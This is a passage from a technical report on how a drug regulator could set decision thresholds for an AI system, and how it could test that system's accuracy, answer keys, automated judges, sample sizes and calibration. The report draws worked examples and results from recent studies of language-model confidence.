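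An outside threshold is easier to change, since the same system can serve all three decisions with a different cut-off for each. But it depends on the system's confidence being accurate for the files in question. Moon adjusted the models' confidence using answers to one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to a different set, and the result was worse than never answering.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to judge a model's answers. On questions like those used in training, the checker accepted more answers than a filter based on the model's own confidence (31% against 20%), and a smaller share of the accepted answers were wrong (14.5% against 23%). But on a second question set, the checker did worse than never answering. The regulator should therefore set and test its threshold on safety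 files that resemble those it will meet in practice and whose correct conclusions are already known.

### When the costs are uncertain

The regulator's λ is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The threshold would then move as follows:

| Decision | λ one-third as large | λ as set | λ three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read first | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| B: investigate | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |
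| C: suspend | 97.1% | 99% | 99.7% |

Across the whole range of λ, the 95% yes passes for decision A and fails for decision C, so the regulator doesn't need a more precise λ for either. Only decision B depends on whether a needless investigation does more than 19 times as much harm as a warranted one does good. If the regulator can't settle that, it can defer, which requires an assessor's review.

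For decision C, raising the threshold from 97.1% to 99.7% lowers the accepted risk of error from 1 in 34 to about 1 in 300.

People can roughly agree on which mistakes are worse without agreeing on λ. Lei and colleagues asked how serious an error would be on each of 1,500 questions, and compared the judgements of 25 people with those of language models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether one mistake was three or thirty times as bad as another.

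*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids assigning costs by limiting the share of cases that may be deferred. This suits an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, but the limit still implies a value for λ. If a shortage of assessors forces the regulator to investigate at 80%, the regulator is acting as though λ were 4 and should ask whether it accepts that value.

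### When an average is the wrong guide

The threshold gives the best average result over many decisions, but some harms don't seem to belong in an average. Suppose the system returns a yes in decision C with a well-calibrated confidence of 99.5%. The expected gain from suspending sales is 0.995 − 0.005 × 99, or 0.50, so suspension is the better choice on average. But out of 1,000 such suspensions, about five would be wrong. One of the five medicines might be a patient's only effective treatment, and that patient could die without it. The 995 justified suspensions would protect other people but wouldn't help that patient.

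One could reply that λ was too low and should have included the deaths. This is partly convincing, because regulators already weigh lives against lives when they approve a medicine with rare fatal side effects. But a higher λ doesn't account for everything the formula leaves out.

This threshold omits the value of waiting. If new reports are likely to settle the question soon, deferring is worth more than 0. If it is worth *v*, the threshold rises to (λ + *v*)/(1 + λ). In decision B, a *v* of 0.5 would raise it from 90% to 95%. Waiting is especially valuable before an irreversible step. But liver failure can be irreversible too, so if the medicine is harmful, waiting may do more damage than acting.

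Another omission is that errors can cluster. The system might misread the reports on a whole class of medicines, and the regulator would then suspend several good treatments at once. Stress cases can show how much this matters. Suppose that conclusions stated at 99.5% are right only 90% of the time for one unusual class. Acting on those has an expected gain of 0.90 − 0.10 × 99, or −9. If one file in ten belongs to that class, the average over all files is 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 9, or −0.45, so suspending treatments on these conclusions would do more harm than good on average. Even if such files were rare enough to leave the average positive, the regulator would have to decide whether it could accept losing that whole class of treatments at once.

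The law or the regulator's own principles may allow no trade-off for some harms. As λ grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%, which no system can guarantee, so an absolute prohibition is clearer. The European Commission's draft rules for medicine manufacturing come close to such a prohibition for critical tasks.

A prohibition has to name a kind of action, such as suspending sales on the system's conclusion alone. It can't rule out every risk of a patient's death, because leaving the medicine on sale also carries that risk. The drawback is that a harmful medicine stays on sale while people check the evidence. The regulator can keep that delay short by using the same 99.5% yes for decisions A and B, whose thresholds it easily meets, so that an assessor reads the file first and an investigation opens the same day.

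## Test cases, answer keys and sample size

The regulator has to test the system on files with known correct answers before relying on the thresholds for decisions A, B and C. What the test can prove depends on which files it includes, how the regulator established the answers and how many files there are.

### Choosing the cases

A test case is one file plus the question the system must answer about it. A random sample of recent files is a good start, because it contains short, badly written and contradictory files in about the proportions the system will receive. The system should also have the same prompt, search tools and documents as in real use. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, likewise advises matching test conditions to real use as far as is practical.

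A random sample contains few rare cases, even when those are the ones where a mistake would do most harm. Suppose 2% of the regulator's files concern medicines for children. A random sample of 400 files would include about eight, too few to learn much from. The regulator could instead test 300 ordinary files and 100 files on children's medicines.

If the system is wrong on 9 of the ordinary files (3%) and 20 of the children's files (20%), its error rate in the test is 29 out of 400, or 7.25%. That overestimates the error rate in everyday work, because children's files make up a quarter of the test but only 2% of the workload. Weighting each group by its share of the workload gives 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 3.3%. The regulator should also report the 20%, since the average hides it, and might decide to defer every file on a children's medicine.

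### Keeping the test unseen

If newspapers and journals covered a medicine's effect on the liver, the model's training data probably included that coverage. A correct yes may then come from the training data instead of the file, in which case the system would do better in the test than on new medicines, which are the ones the regulator needs help with.

The safest test cases are unpublished files that the regulator closed after the model's training data ends. The regulator can also ask the question without the file. If the system gets the answer right from the medicine's name alone, the case is a poor test of how well it reads evidence. Replacing the name with a code can help, although other details may identify the medicine. If the system can search the web, the regulator has to block pages that report the eventual decision. For the same reason, the US standards institute NIST is starting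 a programme that tests models on unseen data in a sealed-off environment.

The regulator's own staff can also spoil a test by trying many prompts on the same files and picking the one that scores best. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 50 files, and each prompt has a true error rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one prompt makes no more than one mistake, an apparent error rate of 2% or less. Different prompts usually make some of the same errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the best prompt will still tend to look better than it is.

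The regulator therefore needs two sets of files, a development set and a final set. Staff can use the development set as often as they like to write prompts and adjust the confidence scores. They run the system on the final set once, after they have finished changing the system and the acceptance limits. All files on one medicine should go into the same set, or staff could tune the system to a medicine that appears again in the final test. If the system fails and they change it in response, the final set has become a development set, and they need new files for the next final test.

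### Making an answer key

Experts often disagree about whether a medicine caused liver injury, so one assessor's opinion makes a weak answer key. A better method is to have two experts assess each file without seeing the system's answer or each other's. When they disagree, a third expert decides and writes down why, or marks the question as unresolved.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version of this to check the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its official answer, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and the internal experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved, for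 reasons including disagreement among experts, unstated assumptions and a need for outside references or further specialist knowledge.

Whether a medicine causes liver injury sometimes becomes clear years later, from further trials and larger studies. The regulator can give the system the file as it stood in 2022 and score its conclusions against those later findings. They are a better answer key than a panel's judgment because they address the question the system's confidence is about, whereas experts who read only the same file may be misled by the same reports.

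A medicine that nobody has linked to liver injury may still be unsafe. Few people may have taken it, or the regulator may have suspended it before more evidence could build up. A model is also most likely to have seen older cases in training. It therefore makes sense to use later findings as the answer key where they are clear, to use expert panels for recent files, and to report the two results separately.

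Test cases that experts cannot settle should stay in the report. They are probably harder than average, so dropping them is likely to make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose experts settle 180 of 200 cases and the system is wrong on 9 of those (5%). If the system were right on all 20 unsettled cases, its error rate would be 4.5%, and if it were wrong on all of them, 14.5%. A limit of 10% falls inside that range, so the test has not shown whether the system meets it.

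### What a wrong key does to calibration

Mistakes in the key can make a well-calibrated system look overconfident. Let *a* be the true share of right conclusions at some confidence level, and let *e* be the share of yes-or-no keys that are wrong, with the mistakes falling at random. The system scores a point when both it and the key are right, or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

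*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of the keys are wrong, conclusions that are right 99% of the time will be scored as right only 94.1% of the time. At 50% accuracy, the measured figure doesn't change. Wrong keys therefore distort the measurement most at high confidence, the range that matters for decision C. A regulator that wants to confirm an error rate below 1% needs a key in which far fewer than 1% of the answers are wrong.

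Zhai and colleagues tested seven real models and found that calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 7 to 10 points for each after the revision. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 45 to 36 overall, and from 63 to 28 on the revised questions alone. Not all of the drop came from correcting the key, because the experts also rewrote faulty questions. The revised key may also favour answers that models tend to give, because models helped to find the faults.

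A regulator that sets its confidence threshold from a faulty answer key may also defer far too often. *IntroConformal* (2026) describes a method that learns a threshold from labelled claims about images. When the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, the threshold rose from 0.940 to 0.964 and the abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%. The measured risk of error fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%, so the method had become needlessly strict.

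Systematic mistakes in the answer key can make the system look safer than it is. If the assessors saw the system's answer before they wrote the key, or relied on the same flawed reports, the key may contain the same errors as the system's answer. Those errors then count as correct conclusions.

### Automated judges

A short program can compare the system's yes-or-no answers with the answer key. Free text, such as an explanation of the mechanism of an injury, is harder to score. Evaluators often use an *automated judge* for this, a language model that marks another model's answers as right or wrong.

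The judge makes mistakes too, so evaluators have to measure them against human labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The judge passes most right answers and a few wrong ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

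true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge marks 80% of the answers right, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65/0.80, or about 81%. The correction is small because the right answers the judge rejects nearly offset the wrong ones it accepts.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the judge marked 1,000 answers, and people had labelled 100 right and 100 wrong answers to measure its errors, the 95% interval would be about 76% to 88%. Treating the judge as perfect would narrow the interval to about 77.5% to 82.5%, which overstates the precision of the result.

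Using a judge may not save labeling work. Lee and colleagues compared accuracy estimates from a corrected judge with estimates made directly from the same number of human labels. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though one did on another benchmark.

### How reliable recent judges are

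*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including models from early 2026. On 350 comparisons where one answer was objectively better, the judges picked it between 65% and 96% of the time; guessing would score about 50%. Judges that did well on one kind of task did not always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth at predicting human preferences but twentieth on the objective comparisons. Two judges gave almost the same verdicts on every repeat, but their choices depended strongly on which answer came first.

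It is also hard to guess whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge passed 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, while human raters passed 72.0%. The judge rejected 97% of the wrong answers (specificity 0.97) but also 15% of the right ones (sensitivity 0.85). The judge in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, was too lenient.

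Some of the disagreement between judges and human annotators comes from the annotators. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three judges to check whether sources supported the claims attached to them. The judges agreed with one annotator 90 to 95% of the time, and with another, who labelled a different sample, 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement. Before a regulator can measure a judge's errors, its own staff have to agree on such rules.

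It also has to measure those errors on answers from its own system. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing an expert grader on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by AI. A judge from the same model family as the system may be especially risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that the two can share gaps in knowledge, so the judge marks the system's errors as correct.

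*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when evaluators reuse one measured on another model's answers. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, this value for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. In one subject, a shared correction made the better of two models look worse, with high apparent confidence. The regulator should therefore measure the judge again whenever it changes the model behind its system.

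Even a good judge is not precise enough for decision C. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would pass 95% of the answers from a perfect system and 94.2% of those from a system that is right 99% of the time. A hundred or so human labels are too few to estimate sensitivity well enough to tell the two systems apart. For decisions with such strict limits, people need to check the answers themselves.

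### How many cases the test needs

Suppose that the system makes no errors in *n* test cases. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Srivastava uses this bound to show that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean cases are enough for error rates below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. When the system makes errors, the bound is the rate at which that many errors or fewer would have a 5% chance. The number of cases needed then rises quickly:

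| Errors in the test | To show a rate below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

These counts assume a random sample of the files the system will process. If the regulator has included extra files on children's medicines, it should apply the table to each group separately.

It also has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 299 cases, sees one error and then adds 174 more to reach 473, it gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

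The smallest test is often a poor choice because, although it costs less than a larger one, it is more likely to reject a good system. A system with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. With 628 cases and up to two errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to 39%.

For decisions B and C, only conclusions that lead to action count. The system may be right about hundreds of files that it would defer, but those successes don't show how often it would trigger a needless investigation. The thresholds of 90% and 99% correspond to break-even error rates of 10% and 1%, so the error limits can't be higher than those rates.

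| | Decision B | Decision C |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate to rule out | 10% | 1% |
| Acted-on conclusions needed, no errors | 29 | 299 |
| Acted-on conclusions needed, one error | 46 | 473 |
| Share of files with a yes above the threshold (invented) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Files to run, no errors | 145 | 5,980 |
| Files to run, one error | 230 | 9,460 |

A modest test is enough for decision B, but decision C needs 6,000 suitable files, which few regulators have. They don't need 6,000 answer keys, though. The system can read every file first, and experts then need to establish the truth only for the 300 or so where it answered yes at 99% or more. The regulator should mix in other files so that the experts can't guess what the system concluded. This shortcut measures only wrong suspensions. To find out how many harmful medicines the system missed, the regulator also needs answer keys for files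 where the system answered no or deferred.

### When cases are related

The counts in the table assume that each case brings new information. Five questions about one file do not, because a single misreading can spoil all five answers. If each file supplies *m* questions, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between errors on questions from the same file. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the system always gets either every question in a file right or every one wrong.

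Suppose the regulator asks five questions about each of 60 files, giving 300 conclusions. With a *ρ* of 0.5, these count as about 300/3, or 100, independent cases. If the system made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent cases would give. With a *ρ* of 1, they would count as only 60 cases, and the bound would be 4.9%. The regulator can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no errors, so the cautious choice is to count files, not conclusions. Running the system five times on each file doesn't add cases.

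Even a large study can contain fewer independent cases than it seems to. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of only 82 papers, about 36 per paper. If the correlation between ratings within a paper (*ρ*) were just 0.1, the 2,960 ratings would provide about as much information as 660 independent ones.

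When the system does make errors, the regulator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole files:

1. Draw 60 files at random from the 60 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every question from each file drawn, and calculate the error rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the rate that 95% of the results do not exceed as the upper bound.

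Suppose the system makes 12 errors on the 300 questions, an error rate of 4%. If the errors fall in 12 different files, this method gives an upper bound of about 6%. If they fall in only three files, with four errors in each, the bound is 8%, because one more bad file would add four errors. Resampling individual questions would miss that difference. If an automated judge scored the answers, the regulator should also resample the human-labelled cases used to measure the judge. The method doesn't work for a test without errors, because every resample would show an error rate of zero. In that case, the regulator should use the formula for clean tests, counting files rather than questions.

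Resampling files also helps estimate how the system will do on next year's files, which is what the regulator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have wider intervals because the test questions are only a sample of it. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A regulator choosing between two such systems would have no firm evidence that the higher-scoring one will make fewer mistakes on new files.

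## Measuring calibration

For each test case, the regulator needs to know how confident the system was and whether its conclusion was right, which the answer key shows. Measures of confidence can come from several sources, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these are not interchangeable. A model can be well calibrated on one kind of confidence and badly calibrated on another, so a test result applies only to the kind the evaluator used.

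### Getting a confidence from a language model

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model because it needs only the text of the reply, but the number can change with the wording of the request, and models tend to give a few high values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Models also round their confidences. When Michael and colleagues asked eleven models to predict lifespans, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A system that rounds this way can state 95% or 100% but nothing in between,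 which makes the 99% threshold for decision C almost meaningless.

Confidence can also be taken from the model's *token probabilities*. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is yes or no, the probability of the "yes" token can serve as the confidence. The regulator would have to run the model itself or use a provider that reveals these probabilities, which many don't. For answers longer than one token, the probabilities also depend on the wording. The same conclusion can be phrased in several ways, so each phrasing may have a low probability even when the conclusion has a high one.

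Token probabilities are especially misleading when the model reasons first. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen3 models answer each question 64 times. At least 94% of the answers had a token probability above 0.99, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that was taken from another question and led to a different answer. The model changed its answer at least 92% of the time and gave the new one a probability close to 1. The final token seems only to copy the reasoning's conclusion, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

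A third method is to run the system several times and count how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 runs answer yes, the confidence is 85%. This method needs only the system's text output, but it multiplies the compute required, and distinguishing 95% from 99% takes hundreds of runs per file. It also assigns 100% confidence to any mistake the model makes on every run, like the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found.

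The regulator can also use a second request for each file to show the model its answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe how models are noticeably more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) makes the same point. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, the prompt presented answers from a prepared list as the model's own. Only 52% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 gave them 54%. The regulator could try presenting the answer as an assessor's draft, but it would have to test whether that helps.

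All of these methods can also assign a confidence to each claim in a long answer. This requires first splitting the answer into claims, which can introduce errors. For example, the extracted claim "it caused jaundice" leaves out the name of the medicine.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose the regulator's system states one of four confidences for each of 200 conclusions, with these results:

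| Stated confidence | Conclusions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0100 |
| 80% | 50 | 38 | 76% | +4 points | 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0100 |
| 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% | +15 points | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.0600 |
| 99% | 30 | 27 | 90% | +9 points | 0.15 × 0.09 = 0.0135 |
| All | 200 | 155 | 77.5% | +7.35 points | 0.0935 |

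A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against stated confidence, with one point per group. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Here the 60% group is slightly above the line and the other three are below it, with the 95% group furthest away.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of conclusions in each group:

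ECE = Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*N*) × |*a<sub>k</sub>* − *c<sub>k</sub>*|

Here *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of conclusions in group *k*, *N* is the total, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the group's accuracy and *c<sub>k</sub>* is its average confidence. The regulator's system has an ECE of 0.0935, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average.

### Brier score, log score and AUROC

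The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each conclusion's stated confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the conclusion is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can be calculated without grouping the conclusions. Lower scores are better. In the 95% group, each right conclusion adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum of squares, and each wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The group's total is 64 × 0.0025 + 16 × 0.9025 = 14.60. The other groups add 9.20, 9.20 and 2.94, so the Brier score is 35.94/200, or 0.180.

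When every conclusion in a group has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*N*)(*c<sub>k</sub>* − *a<sub>k</sub>*)² − Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*N*)(*a<sub>k</sub>* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the overall accuracy. The first part measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination and lowers the score, because it grows when some groups are much more accurate than others. The last depends only on overall accuracy. For the regulator's system, the sum is

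0.0111 − 0.0058 + 0.1744 = 0.1797

A program that gave the same answers but stated 77.5% confidence in every one would score 0.1744. Taken at face value, the system's varied confidences score slightly worse than that constant, because miscalibration adds about twice as much to the score as discrimination removes. If the system's confidences matched its accuracy in each group, it would score 0.1686.

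The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a system gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is *p* and the system states *c*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a system's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right. A system that is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.160 if it always states 80% confidence and 0.1825 if it always states 95%.

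The *log score* is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the system gave to what turned out to be true. A wrong conclusion stated at 99% adds 4.6 to the sum being averaged and one at 99.9% adds 6.9, whereas their Brier penalties are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998). That makes the log score useful for decision C. The regulator's system scores 0.596, which is worse than the 0.533 for always stating 77.5%. A single wrong conclusion at 100% makes the log score infinite, so evaluators usually cap the confidence, for example at 99.9%. The cap can determine which system scores best, so evaluators should choose it before the test.

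The measure of discrimination described earlier is usually called *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a right conclusion has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting a tie as half. Pairing each of the regulator's 155 right conclusions with each of its 45 wrong ones makes 6,975 pairs. The AUROC across these pairs is 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

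### Why ECE can mislead

ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the conclusions. If the regulator merges the 60% and 80% groups, the new group's average confidence and accuracy are both 71.1%, because the underconfidence in one original group cancels the overconfidence in the other. ECE falls from 0.0935 to 0.0735, although no answer or confidence has changed. Merging groups can never raise ECE, so an evaluator can make a system look better calibrated by using fewer groups.

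Small samples push ECE in the other direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system states 90% for ten conclusions. The gap is zero only if exactly nine are right, which happens 39% of the time. Any other result leaves a gap of at least 10 points. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, good luck in one group can't offset bad luck in another, so the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated system is above zero. For a calibrated group of *n* conclusions with accuracy *p*, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

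0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the regulator's system were perfectly calibrated, its four groups would still give an ECE of about 0.033 on average. If all 200 conclusions had a confidence of around 80% and the regulator divided them into twenty groups of ten, a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average, which is higher than the miscalibrated system's actual ECE of 0.0935.

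*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) measured this bias using simulated systems whose true calibration was known, modelled on the confidences of real image classifiers. The bias was largest for the best-calibrated systems. In another simulation, a test with fewer than 500 cases could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, and detecting miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. A regulator with 200 files can therefore find a serious problem but can't confirm that calibration is excellent.

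Some of these problems have remedies. Roelofs and colleagues found that groups with equal numbers of conclusions gave less biased results than the usual groups, which cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. With the usual groups, most of a model's answers often fall in the top one, leaving the others almost empty. The researchers also propose choosing the number of groups by starting with two and adding more for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each group to the next. This method had the least bias on realistic data.

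Another remedy is to subtract from each group's squared gap the amount that chance would produce, which is about *a<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>k</sub>*)/(*n<sub>k</sub>* − 1). In the regulator's 95% group, the squared gap falls only from 0.0225 to 0.0205, so most of it is real. In the 60% and 80% groups, the result is negative, so chance alone could easily explain their gaps. Over all four groups, the miscalibration part of the Brier score falls from 0.0111 to 0.0077.

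The regulator can also simulate a calibrated system. For each of the 200 conclusions, it randomly draws a right or wrong result, using the stated confidence as the probability of being right. It then calculates ECE and repeats the process 10,000 times. About 95% of the simulated values would be below 0.06, so an actual ECE of 0.0935 is strong evidence of miscalibration. If several conclusions come from the same file, the simulation has to allow for that, or it will underestimate the gaps that chance can produce.

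ECE also doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. In Michael and colleagues' results, o3 had an ECE of 0.15 on science questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same ECE on true-or-false trivia. But o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 83%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 99%. Underconfidence like o3's would make the regulator defer many files for no reason, and overconfidence like Gemini's would make it open needless investigations. Average confidence minus accuracy shows which kind of error a system makes, though overconfidence on some files can cancel underconfidence on others. Publishing the whole table of groups, with the number of conclusions in each, is safer and also shows whether a system states nearly the same confidence every time.

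### The Berkeley and USC study

Michael and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Southern California, preregistered their study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. Overall confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely between tasks. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%.

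Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It probably occurs because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so accuracy falls further than confidence on hard questions and rises further on easy ones.

LifeEval tests calibration with one type of question. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

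The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their guesses were hardly more accurate, so the difference came mainly from confidence levels that better matched their accuracy. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Without those answers, the averages were 0.044 for the reasoning models and 0.133 for the chat models, but each of those three models had only 35 to 45 answers left.

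For the regulator, the hard-easy effect means that calibration on one mix of files may not carry over to another. If the test contains mostly clear-cut files, the system may look well calibrated or even too cautious, but be overconfident on difficult files. One way to check is to report calibration separately for files on which the experts initially disagreed.

### Results from newer models

All of the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, some from 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875,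 and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration. One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. These scores combine accuracy with calibration, so they can't show by themselves which model's confidence is most trustworthy.

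*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test closer to the regulator's task. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in one condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the other. The table shows results for two of the models, with ECE calculated from Sánchez's confidence groups.

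| Model and folder | Answers stated at 90–100% | Average confidence of those | Accuracy of those | ECE, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, needed documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, needed documents only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 0.19 |

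With only the needed documents, Fable 5's highest confidence levels almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its answers at 80–89% confidence were right only 65% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These figures are rough because 41 questions repeated three times provide much less information than 123 separate ones. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. With the full folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80%, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

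Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no section on calibration in its contents. It reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions answered from memory, and so gives both more right and more wrong answers. This doesn't show how often conclusions stated with 95% confidence are right, so the regulator has to measure that itself.

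### How training changes calibration

A language model trained only to predict text has reasonably well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Further training to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves.

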